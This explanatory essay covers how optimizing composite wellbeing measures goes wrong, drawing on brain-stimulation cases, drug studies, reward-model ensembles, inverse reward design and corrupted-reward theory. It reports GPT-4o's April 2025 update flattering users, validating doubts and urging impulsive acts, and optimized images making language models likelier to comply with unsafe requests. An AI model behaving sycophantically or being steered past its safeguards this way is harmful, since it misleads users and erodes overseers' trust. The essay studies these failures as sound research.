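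Showing how an action raises a measure is harder than showing that it does. A quieter bedroom and a sleeping pill both lengthen sleep, and a wrist tracker's readings may look the same for both. One useful test is to stop the action and see how quickly the measures fall back. In 2003, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano first tried treating severe depression with deep brain stimulation, which sends current through implanted electrodes to a chosen spot in the brain. The science writer Lone Frank reports in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* that the patient felt a sudden calm and lost it as soon as the current went off. Her circumstances can't explain the change, since she was in an operating theatre throughout.

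A slow, lasting effect is less informative, because it could have come by any route. Mayberg's patients mostly improved over months, without euphoria, and she described the treatment as lifting a foot off the brake. Some of that improvement probably came from changes in their lives, as people who could move again began to do things, but the stimulation started it. So a direct route doesn't make an action bad, and the check can only identify actions that a composite can't judge.

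Once the builder has found an action that raises every measure, the simplest response is to prevent the optimizer from taking it. Another is to add a measure from the top layer, such as whether the person saw friends this week. A drug taken alone in a bedroom wouldn't raise that measure, though a service could still raise it by arranging visits that nobody enjoys.

### The man who asked for a higher setting

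The best-known human case is a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Doctors had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, and the stimulation had worked well on his symptoms. When the battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked the man to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10 at each one. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012. The table uses the ratings reported in Nautilus and adds the score the minimum rule would have given at each setting. Calm is 11 minus the anxiety rating, with a complete absence of anxiety counted as an anxiety rating of 1.

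| Setting | Well-being | Anxiety | Calm | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 volts | 10 | none | 10 | 10 |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 | 4 | at most 4 |

At 4 volts, he compared the feeling to being high on drugs, and his dejected face broke into a huge smile. The ratings and his expression agreed completely, though nothing in his life had changed since the 2-volt setting a few moments earlier. At 5 volts, the ecstasy felt almost out of control, and his anxiety rose sharply again.

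An optimizer using the minimum rule would therefore have chosen 4 volts. Synofzik and the patient settled on 3, where the patient felt roughly normal on both scales and the battery would last longer. The next day, he asked for a higher voltage because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, arguing that a person should leave room for moods to swing both ways and for good events to feel good. After a while, the patient stopped coming to his check-ups.

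The request matters for a composite because a choice is one more measure, and this one pointed the same way as the ratings and the smile. Only anxiety pointed the other way, and it did so one volt too late to steer the optimizer away from the maximum. Nobody knows whether 4 volts would have harmed him. He had been anxious for years, and relief from anxiety is a real good. Synofzik and his colleagues did not think raising happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they objected that there was no evidence of benefit to set against the considerable cost. More ratings at the bedside couldn't have supplied that evidence.

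Interviews with later patients suggest that patients would usually endorse the higher setting in their reports. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* draws on interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom described hypomanic phases, or spells of unusually high mood and energy. These typically followed an increase in voltage and lasted about two days. Most of the seven enjoyed them and wished they had lasted longer, while two found their high spirits a bit too much. Nine of the 18 also reported memory problems and six had trouble finding words, neither of which a happiness questionnaire measures.

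### Smiles, hearts and families

Brain stimulation can also produce the smile. *What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder in whom stimulation near the nucleus accumbens caused both euphoria and a smile on the side of the face opposite the active electrode. An observer could spot a one-sided smile as odd, but a program that scored only how far the mouth moved would count it.

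Clinicians have considered using such smiles to choose which electrode contact to switch on. According to *Deep brain stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder*, a smile or mirth might indicate a more effective contact, though nobody yet knows how well it predicts recovery. Current can also produce a sign of emotion directly, which makes it harder to interpret. If the current affects the facial muscles by one path and mood by another, the smile and the mood rating will rise together even though neither is evidence for the other.

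Heart rate is more likely to diverge from the other measures. The ventral tegmental area, deep in the midbrain, contains many of the dopamine cells that supply the reward regions. *Functional Circuitry Effect of Ventral Tegmental Area Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that patients who received stimulation there for cluster headaches had a racing heart, raised blood pressure, double vision and feelings of panic at higher voltages. A composite that included heart rate would have registered a problem, but so would one based only on how patients said they felt. These effects, like the anxiety at 5 volts, mark the point where stimulation becomes unpleasant, and the measures would not diverge if an optimizer stopped just short of it.

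A case published in the journal *Pain* in 1986 shows what can happen below that point. Doctors implanted an electrode in a middle-aged American woman's thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain, to relieve unbearable chronic pain. She could stimulate herself with a device, and she discovered that it was erotic near full power. Over two years, according to Nautilus, she pressed the button for whole days, lost interest in her husband and children, and often neglected to wash. Her heart repeatedly went into atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and she developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current.

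Her own choices would have been the most misleading measure, since few people ever pursue anything so single-mindedly. Her heart rhythm showed a problem, but a service that recorded only her average pulse might have missed it. The clearest signs were in the top layer, where her marriage and household were breaking down, and her family pressed her to seek help. This is a good reason to include ratings by people who know the person. Friends and relatives partly repeat what the person tells them, as discussed earlier, but they can also see signs such as unwashed clothes for themselves.

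A mood scale can miss some negative experiences. *Losing Meaning* notes that some people with stimulators have described alienation, a loss of vitality or "feeling like a robot", though it is unclear how common this is or whether stimulation causes it. A patient could rate their mood an 8 and still feel like a robot, so a composite needs at least one open question to capture such reports.

### Euphoriant drugs

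Drug experiments have an advantage over the surgical cases because researchers can give the same person a placebo on another day without anyone in the room knowing which is which. The psychologists Margaret Wardle and Harriet de Wit did this with MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, in a study reported in 2014. Their 36 volunteers, all of whom had taken MDMA before, each received a low dose, a higher dose and a placebo in separate sessions. The drug had its usual effects on mood, heart rate and blood pressure. It also made the volunteers' bodies react more strongly to pictures of happy faces. They used more positive words in conversation and felt that their partner understood them better.

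One drug therefore changed mood, the body's response to happy faces, speech and the cardiovascular system in the same session. But the effects were not strongly related, so a volunteer with a large change in mood did not necessarily have a large change in anything else. A city that averaged its residents' scores would see every measure rise together, so the drug could mislead it. A service that followed one person could catch the problem, because that person's measures would often disagree.

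MDMA and cocaine make the heart beat faster. This lowers the score in a composite that treats a slow pulse as a sign of contentment, but raises it in one that treats arousal as a sign of excitement, where the drug then raises every measure. Builders usually choose how to score pulse to suit the kind of happiness they have in mind, and that choice determines which drugs can raise every measure in their composite.

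Brain measurements don't add much protection here. In 1997, the psychiatrist Nora Volkow and her colleagues scanned regular cocaine users and found that the more of the brain's dopamine transporters the drug blocked, the stronger the high people reported. The same year, Hans Breiter and colleagues gave cocaine or salt water to people dependent on cocaine and asked them to rate their rush and craving during the scan. Activity in several regions followed the brief rush, but activity in the nucleus accumbens lasted longer and was more closely tied to craving. A builder who used that region as the brain measure would have seen its activity rise with the reported high and taken this as confirmation, when it was probably tracking craving.

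The MDMA experiment did not use a brain scanner, and the cocaine experiments did not score facial expressions. It is reasonable to expect that a single dose could raise self-reported happiness, facial expression scores and brain signal in one person, but this is an inference from separate groups of people.

### Optimizing one measure in a language model

It would be unethical to search through thousands of ways of stimulating a person for the one that raises a chosen measure most. *AI Wellbeing* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, reports such a search on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The paper leaves open whether these models are conscious. It examines whether they behave as though some experiences were good for them and others bad, which it calls functional wellbeing, and whether different ways of measuring this agree.

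The main measure was a forced choice. The team inserted two transcripts into a model's memory as if it had taken part in both conversations, and asked which one had made it "more happy / less sad". From many such choices they worked out a score for each experience, using a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each experience has an average value μ and a spread σ, and

P(the model picks A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

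where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal quantity falls below *z*. If A's average value is 1 point higher than B's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should pick A about 92 per cent of the time.

For a second measure, the model rated, from 1 to 7, how happy one experience had made it. A third was how often the model used a tool for ending a conversation. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a critical review of this research, Williams (2026) reports that the ratings and the forced choices correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models. Ren and colleagues found that the measures agreed more closely in larger models.

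With a correlation of 0.47, each measure accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. That correlation is modest for two nearly identical questions put to the same system, and only slightly higher than the one between people's ratings of themselves and their friends' ratings of them.

The team then built inputs to raise the forced-choice score as far as possible. For images, they started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted every pixel slightly in whichever direction raised the score. In one run described in *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a summary of the study, the score began at around −2, passed that of the best natural image after about 75 steps, and levelled off near 4.5 by step 500. The finished images look like static to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas and a smiling woman holding a baby. In a joint ranking with 644 written descriptions,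 these images, which the team calls euphorics, placed above at least 97 per cent of the descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured.

The optimization had used only the forced choices, but other measures improved too. Average self-ratings rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the sentiment of the models' free writing rose by 0.48 on the team's scale. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the images also made a model less likely to end a conversation. In another test, a model chose repeatedly among four unlabelled options, each leading to a different pool of images. Over 100 rounds, three models picked the option with the euphoric images 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance. Standard tests of ability showed no meaningful decline, and none of the well-being measures got worse. The one reported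 drawback, which those measures don't cover, was that euphoric images made models somewhat more willing to comply with unsafe requests, in most cases by less than 5 percentage points.

### Two readings of the same result

Ren and colleagues take the result as evidence that the measures reflect one construct, the psychologists' term for a quantity that several measures are supposed to share. If the measures were unrelated, optimizing one should leave the others unchanged. This argument is sensible, and researchers use similar ones to defend questionnaires.

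The other reading is that one manipulation moved every indicator without any well-being behind them. All of the measures are outputs of one network. A model that interprets static as kittens and smiling families has, in effect, seen a very cheerful picture, which makes cheerful answers more likely on every question that follows. On both readings, the images act on a common cause of the measures. The readings differ on whether that cause should be called well-being, and more measures of the same kind can't settle this.

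Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, presses this point. He asks what an internal state would have to do to play the role of valence, the quality that makes a state pleasant or unpleasant, even if nobody consciously felt it. He grants that the internal states found by Ren and colleagues and two other teams meet some minimal conditions, since they vary in degree between positive and negative and respond to events in a fairly orderly way. But he argues that a preference, a judgement that something is valuable, or a belief about how a character feels could meet the same conditions. A preference, for instance, might involve wanting something without liking it.

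He also distrusts the wording. Asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, which may prompt it to play a character who can. Jeff Sebo, who directs the Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy at New York University, similarly told Gioino that the system may be representing what a helpful assistant would feel in this situation. If so, larger models may agree more closely only because they play the part more consistently.

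The tool for ending conversations looks like a more independent check because it records an action. Williams calls it the closest any of the three teams came to testing whether these states motivate a model to get away from something. But the link between low scores and ending the conversation was much stronger in some models than in others. Developers also train models to recognize harmful requests, and that training could cause both the low scores and the decision to end the conversation. Williams also objects that the experiment had no matching test of whether a model seeks more of what it scores highly. The repeated choice among four options partly answers that objection, but its images had been optimized to match the same model's preferences, so it is not very surprising that the model preferred them.

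An obvious next step is to change a model's internal state directly and leave the input alone. Ren and colleagues predicted forced choices from the internal activity of 12 models with 82.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 per cent from the fitted scores, but they did not try changing that activity. Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues (2026) did so in a related experiment. Pushing a model's activity along the direction that tracked its preferences made it choose tasks it would normally pass over. However, removing that direction left its ordinary choices essentially unchanged, and the push had no effect in a larger model.

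Tracing routes in a table of actions can mislead, because an action that changes a measure may not be what normally produces it. If stimulating some region of the brain raises people's happiness ratings, it doesn't follow that a good marriage raises them through the same region, or that activity there is a good measure of how the marriage is going.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found robust correlations between models' stated preferences and their behaviour, but only in certain models and more clearly under some conditions than others. A second experiment used questions from a human well-being questionnaire, and the models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers reworded the prompts. A builder could use the same test on a happiness measure. If a person's score changes when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't, the measure is picking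 up something besides happiness.

### What carries over to people

Part of Williams's criticism doesn't apply to people. Nobody seriously doubts that the patient in Tübingen felt something at 4 volts, or that his rating described it. The remaining doubt is whether an action that raises every rating also improves a person's life. The language-model experiment is relevant to that question even if models feel nothing.

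A measure kept out of the optimization target works as an independent check only if it depends on something that the optimized action doesn't affect. Asking the same person two questions may not meet that condition, but asking one question and checking their bank statement probably would. Holding a measure back as a check is common advice. Ren and colleagues effectively did this with self-ratings and sentiment, and both rose along with the target.

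It is harder to raise every measure at once in people than in language models. Every measure in the experiment came from one network, and nearly all of them consisted of text. In people, heart rate and sweating don't depend much on what the person decides to say. The measures did disagree in the human cases, as shown by the headache patients' racing hearts and the anxiety at 5 volts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a composite of four questionnaires than about one that includes a pulse, a relative's opinion and rent records.

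Searching a person's responses is also much slower, because nobody can compute how each input affects a human brain the way the team could compute how every pixel affected a model's score. A service that tries different content on the same user every day and keeps whatever raises the score does a crude version of the same search.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* also reports that an image optimized for one model had little or no effect on another. If something similar holds for people, a service that learns about each user separately could find an action that raises every measure for one person and does nothing for the next. A builder who tested the listed actions on a panel of volunteers would see no change in the average and mark the row as safe. The check would have to cover how the service searches for actions as well as the actions on the list, and look at the individuals whose measures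 rose furthest together.

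## Using disagreement between measures to stop and ask a person

A builder can list in advance the actions that would raise every measure, but a service that keeps searching will eventually propose something nobody listed, so it needs a rule for such proposals. If the measures fail for different reasons, they should disagree when one of them fails. The service can then use deferral, handing the decision to a person whenever the measures disagree too much. The cautious rules described earlier only lower the score of a disputed action, and the service still takes whichever action scores highest.

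### Setting up the rule

The builder first puts the measures on a common scale, as when averaging them, using each measure's mean and standard deviation over a record of ordinary actions. This record has to be separate from the actions the optimizer searches through, as Afrin and Shihab specify for AI judges. Otherwise, if the optimizer had already found a way to inflate self-reports, inflated self-reports would look normal.

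Putting everybody on one scale still leaves personal habits in the scores. Suppose a resident rarely smiles, so her smile score sits one unit below her other three scores whatever the service does. Her scores for every action then have a spread of 0.43 before any other disagreement is added, and she will set off more alarms than her neighbours. Afrin and Shihab show that the same thing happens when one AI judge is harsher than the others on a particular question. Scoring each person's change from her own baseline removes the habit's effect on the scores.

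For each proposed action, the service then computes the spread of the *J* scores, usually their standard deviation:

spread = √[((score₁ − mean)² + … + (scoreⱼ − mean)²) / *J*].

The system can't measure the effects of an action it hasn't taken, so the scores have to come from a prediction or from a short trial with no lasting effects.

The simplest response to a spread above the threshold is to halt. That works for a proposal the service hasn't started, but halting midway can do harm, for instance by suddenly withdrawing a sleeping pill that someone has taken for months. Asking a person takes time and helps only if that person knows something the measures miss. The service should describe the action and show the separate scores, since the mean alone would hide the disagreement that prompted the question. When nobody is available, the service can fall back on a default that the builder has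 already checked, such as last week's routine. Doing nothing can also do harm, such as when it leaves a resident lonely for another week.

### False alarms and misses

A low threshold stops many harmless actions, and a high one lets more distorted scores through. The severity of this tradeoff depends on how well the measures agree on ordinary actions. If four measures follow normal distributions on the common scale and every pair correlates at *r*, then four times the squared spread, divided by 1 − *r*, follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution gives the share of ordinary actions above any threshold. The last column below shows how far a distortion would have to push one measure to reach the 1 per cent threshold if the four scores otherwise agreed exactly.

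| Correlation *r* | Ordinary actions stopped at a threshold of 1 | Threshold that stops 1% of ordinary actions | Distortion of one measure that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | almost none | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 2% | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 13% | 1.41 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.60 | 3.7 |

People's reports of their own happiness correlate with friends' ratings or facial expressions at only about 0.3 to 0.4. If happiness measures agree only about that well across actions, a happiness service belongs near the bottom of the table. It would need a threshold of about 1.4 to keep false alarms at 1 per cent, and coaching alone would have to raise self-reports by more than three standard deviations to reach it. Four questionnaires that correlate at 0.9 would allow a much more sensitive threshold, but they would probably share most of their errors.

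False alarms are a bigger problem when distorted proposals are rare. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are distorted, a service with a threshold of 1 and measures that correlate at 0.3 will stop about 125 of the 990 ordinary ones. Even if it also catches all ten distorted ones, the reviewer will see about twelve false alarms for every real one and may start approving everything.

The threshold should also depend on what mistakes cost. Let asking cost *c*, let a bad action cost *h*, and let *p* be the probability that an action with a given spread is bad. If the person asked always recognizes a bad action, asking is worthwhile when

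*p* × *h* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*h*.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides figures for trying this out. Its nine AI models, the panel mentioned earlier that was worth about two independent votes, judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were right on about 90.9 per cent of them. On the other 681, their majority answer was right 63.1 per cent of the time.

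A service that asked a person whenever the nine disagreed would catch about 251 of the 280 wrong answers, but would also check 430 right ones with a person. By the cost rule, this policy makes sense if a wrong answer is between about 2.7 and 11 times as bad as asking. Below that range, asking is never worthwhile. Above it, the service should ask even when all nine agree, because they are still wrong in 9 per cent of those cases. Kohli calculates that independent judges would be wrong in about 0.02 per cent of them.

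*Trust or Escalate* (2024) lets the user set how often an AI judge must agree with people. The method uses the judge's confidence to decide when to trust its verdict and when to pass the case to a stronger judge. On one set of chatbot answers, GPT-4 almost never reached 80 per cent agreement with people. The method guaranteed more than 80 per cent agreement with much cheaper models, and still gave a verdict in almost 80 per cent of the cases. People can judge a chatbot's answer by reading it, but a builder who wanted such a guarantee for happiness would need an anchor for many past actions. Even then, a guarantee based on ordinary actions wouldn't extend to brain stimulation.

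### The four actions again

In the invented example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.22 for help with sleep, 0.46 for the friend's visit, 0.56 for direct brain stimulation and 1.63 for coaching. With a threshold of 1, the service would stop and ask about coaching, which does no good, but go ahead with stimulation, the only action that does harm. A threshold of 0.5 would stop both and allow the other two, but a builder could pick that number only by already knowing what each action does. With measures that correlate at 0.3, it would also stop about 70 per cent of ordinary actions.

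Afrin and Shihab explain the failure by splitting each measure's error into a part *c* that all the measures share and a part *u* that belongs to that measure alone. With *J* measures,

variance of the average error = var(*c*) + var(*u*)/*J*,

expected squared spread = ((*J* − 1)/*J*) × var(*u*).

The second formula leaves out the shared error because it shifts all the scores equally. The two quantities add up to the total error variance of a single measure. So if that total stays fixed, measures that share more of their error have a smaller spread and a less accurate average. With four measures and a total error variance of 1, uncorrelated errors give an error variance of 0.25 for the average and a squared spread of 0.75 between the measures. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the average's error variance rises to 0.925 and the squared spread falls to 0.075.

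Stimulation has a true benefit of −1, so its four errors are 4.0, 3.5, 3.0 and 4.5. They share an average error of 3.75, and the spread of 0.56 reflects only how the errors differ from that average. Coaching has an average error of 1.2, less than a third of stimulation's, but its spread is almost three times as large.

Afrin and Shihab's proof about shared error implies that no better formula can recover the missing part. The four scores could be the same if stimulation really improved the resident's life by 2.75.

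An anchor can reveal error that the measures share, but a single noisy anchor exaggerates it, as the stand-in for true quality could in the audit of reward models. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two anchors whose errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the measures. For each case, the builder calculates the composite's gap from each anchor, subtracts that anchor's average gap, and multiplies the two results. Averaging these products over many cases cancels the anchors' errors and estimates the variance of the composite's error. In their simulation, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of the true variance of 0.625 however noisy the anchors were. Good pairs of anchors are hard to find, though. When they compared two reward models from different families as anchors, the models correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and at −0.21 on open-ended questions.

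### How well spread tracks error in practice

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within a group of models shows where the group is wrong. They trained groups of reward models to predict which of two summaries people would prefer, then used the groups to choose 4,096 comparisons to get human judgements on. Choosing the comparisons with the most disagreement between models made the models no more accurate than choosing at random.

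To find out why, they trained another model on all the human judgements and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could calculate each group's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three models and at most 0.36 with 42, so spread accounted for no more than about 13 per cent of the variation in error. They suspect the models were too alike because all started from the same pretrained language model.

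Asking people to judge the comparisons a model was least sure about didn't help either. Gleave and Irving think this favoured comparisons that people disagree about, where one more opinion teaches a model little. Likewise, if someone's friends would disagree about whether a gruelling hike made for a good day, a happiness service can't settle the question by asking one of them.

Newer results are mixed. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data still disagreed about the same answers, and interprets this as a real difference in what they had learned. This suggests the spread isn't just noise, but it doesn't show that the spread is largest where the models are wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagree more as optimization moves answers away from familiar ones. A rising rate of alarms can therefore be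 a sign that the optimizer is moving toward unfamiliar answers, even though some bad answers in their study scored well with every model.

Using more accurate measures doesn't necessarily make disagreement between them a more useful warning. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten AI judges, made from five small models with two styles of instruction each, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, choosing the right answer 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors correlated at 0.56, compared with 0.21 for the ten, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They made fewer mistakes, but disagreement would reveal a smaller share of them. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the group's equivalent from about 1.9 independent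 judges to 3.8. This is a reason to keep a cruder measure of a different kind, such as a relative's opinion, alongside the better ones in a happiness composite.

Hossain and colleagues also propose a way to discount agreement between measures that tend to fail together. If *n* measures support a decision, its score is

*n* / √(sum of the error correlations among them),

where the sum includes each measure's correlation of 1 with itself and counts every pair twice. Three app-usage measures with errors that correlate at 0.9 give an action a score of 3/√8.4, or 1.04. Two measures with unrelated errors give it 1.41. A service could ask a person whenever this score is low, even if every measure it has agrees. The correlations have to come from a small set of cases with trusted answers, so this needs an anchor too. The evidence for using it routinely is thin. A selection procedure that could choose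 between this method, plain majority voting and two other rules chose majority voting on all eight sets of fact-checking questions.

Passing doubtful cases to another machine may achieve little. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge, and reports only small gains from a cascade, which passes cases from one judge to the next. The language models repeated nearly all of the other judge's confident errors, even when told to avoid its known weaknesses. Overly literal reading, similar training or other causes could explain this, and the data don't separate them. A person can at least look for evidence outside the scores.

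### Treating the measures as evidence about the goal

Another approach to caution starts from doubt about what the builder meant by the composite. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, develop it for robots. A designer writes a score with certain situations in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour there. The score is good evidence of what she wants in those situations and poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. They express this as

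P(score | true goal) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that the score produces in the design setting),

where a higher β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible goal, given the score she wrote. Goals that would have led to the same behaviour in the design setting come out about equally likely, even if they differ sharply elsewhere.

In their experiments, a robot crossed a grid to reach a target, preferring dirt to grass. The design setting contained no lava, but 5 per cent of the test setting was lava. In one version the robot had two sensors. Their readings matched on every kind of terrain in the design setting, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its score literally could drive into the lava if the lava was closer than the target. The cautious robot had no reason to trust one sensor over the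 other, so it planned for the least favourable of the likely goals and went to the real target, where the two readings matched.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when software first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target. Software that sorts every face into one of six emotions carries a similar risk.

The sensors resemble self-reports and friends' ratings that agreed while the builder was checking them. But the method improves on spread only if the service records more about an action than its scores. Suppose the service uses just the four scores, and every weighted average of them is a possible goal. Stimulation then gets at least 2.0 on every goal, and the service goes ahead. Now suppose the service also records whether an action works directly on the nervous system, and that no action in the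 builder's trials did. Any weight on that feature fits the trials equally well. One possible weight is −5, which lowers stimulation's mean score from 2.75 to −2.25, so the service would refuse or ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the possible goals need not be the same as the possible proxies, so a feature that the composite ignores can still count.

The same reasoning would also block a useful sleeping pill. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava, and they expect follow-up questions to the designer to be the key next step. The method does help the service choose a question, such as how the builder values direct effects on the nervous system, which is easier to answer than whether a spread of 0.56 is acceptable.

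Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point, for the same reason the minimum rule needed a common zero. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan cautiously. If the robot compares each route with staying where it is, it tends to stay put when it is very unsure, which corresponds to halting. If it compares each route with its usual results in the design setting, it tries to repeat those results, which corresponds to falling back on a tested routine. The second baseline worked best in the 2017 experiments, probably because the two settings were so similar. The model also assumes that the designer's errors are not systematic and that something close to the true goal is among the possibilities. Both assumptions could fail if the builder had never thought of freedom.

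### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI had to settle a disagreement of this kind before updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published guidelines, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

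OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Because ratings can favour agreeable answers, the added measure worked against the primary signal. A few days earlier, OpenAI wrote in a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

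The tests before release mostly looked good. The offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, raised little concern, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, though people at the company had discussed the risk for a while. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

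OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update based only on these impressions. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

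The offline evaluations and the user test both looked good and neither measured sycophancy, so the spread between them would have been small. Only the testers dissented, and because they gave no number, OpenAI treated their dissent as an opinion to weigh against data. A rule set in advance could have made the same dissent trigger a stop. However, this is OpenAI's own account, written with hindsight, and the company doesn't say how often testers had found earlier versions slightly off when nothing was wrong. An outsider therefore can't estimate how many false alarms such a rule would cause.

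OpenAI then committed to treating behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It said it would do so based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when user tests look good, so one conflicting measure can stop a release. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight for hands-on testing and, in some cases, an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback. The sycophancy tests fill the gap that caused this failure, and letting a tester's impression block a launch may help with faults that nobody has thought to measure. The early trial is a less obvious remedy, because the trial users in April liked the flattering version. A person who settles disagreements between measures needs an independent view, and may lose it after weeks of flattery from the service.

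## When the optimizer can act on the person being measured

A service can change the person it measures through flattery, stimulation or drugs. The problem becomes more general when an optimizer has many such actions and keeps getting better at choosing among them.

### The limit argument

Let *s* stand for everything about a person's body and mind at one moment. Apart from random error, each measure taken from the person is a function of *s*, such as *f*₁(*s*) for smiles and *f*₂(*s*) for answers. A composite applies some rule *g* to these measures:

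composite = *g*(*f*₁(*s*), *f*₂(*s*), …) = *h*(*s*).

However many measures go in, and whether *g* takes their mean, their minimum or anything else, the result *h* is a single function of the person's state. If an optimizer can bring about any state in some range and can find the one where *h* is highest, it will bring about that one. The builder has checked that *h* follows well-being among ordinary states, but the highest-scoring state may be nothing like those, and nothing in the construction of *h* ensures that it is good to be in.

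Adding measures changes which states score highest. As a simplified example, suppose that a state consists of 20 features, each on or off, giving about a million states. Four measures each track three different features and score highest when all three are on. The top score then fixes 12 features and leaves 8 free, so 256 states share it. If a good life also needs three of those eight, say remembering one's past, understanding one's situation and being able to say no, only 32 of the 256 are good. A fifth measure that tracks one of the three cuts the tied states to 128 and keeps the same 32 good ones, so the share of good states rises from one in eight to one in four. An optimizer that breaks ties by choosing the state that is easiest to maintain will still favour the bad states if the missing features take effort to keep up.

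With enough measures, the builder could cover every feature in the cartoon. But nobody has a full list of the features of a real person, and some of what matters may not be a feature of the person at all. For example, a man whose friends only pretend to like him could be in exactly the same state as a man whose friends really like him.

The argument holds only if the optimizer has the reach to produce the high-scoring state and the search power to find it. A service that only recommends walks has little of either. Either the person's good must also depend on more than their inner state, or the measures must rank some inner states wrongly. *Embedded Agency* points out that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization don't appear until that optimization is powerful enough, so weak search can hide the problem.

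Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove a related result about machines that learn from rewards. In each state the machine receives an observed reward, which may differ from the true one in any way. Both lie between 0 and 1. Every such world has a mirror world where the true rewards are reversed, so that 0.9 becomes 0.1, and the corruption changes to match, so that the machine receives the same observed rewards and acts the same way. Suppose that over 100 steps the best strategy earns a true total of 90, the worst earns 10, and the machine earns 70. In the mirror world the machine earns 30, and the best possible total is again 90. Its regret, or shortfall from the best, is 20 in the first world and 60 in the mirror world. Whatever the machine earns, the two regrets add up to 80, so at least one of them is 40 or more, which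 is half the worst strategy's regret.

Everitt and colleagues say that this is not surprising, because a corruption that can take any form leaves no connection between what the machine observes and what is true. A builder therefore has to assume something about where the measures go wrong. They assume that the designers have made sure that some states are safe, and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Even under these assumptions, and in a world simplified in other ways, a machine that uses Bayes' rule to correct for corruption can lose nearly as much as possible.

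### The hedonist reply

Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good for a person in itself. If the highest-scoring state is also the most pleasant, a hedonist can say that the optimizer has succeeded and that the rest of us are uneasy only because the state is unfamiliar. This reply accepts that the optimizer can act on the person and search widely for high-scoring states, but denies that a person's good depends on anything beyond their inner state.

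In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it all to be real. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and not merely experience doing them. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along. Many chose to stay, so part of the reluctance may be attachment to whatever life one already has. The thought experiment doesn't refute hedonism, but it suggests that a service that plugged people in would override the wishes of many of them, whichever theory of well-being is right.

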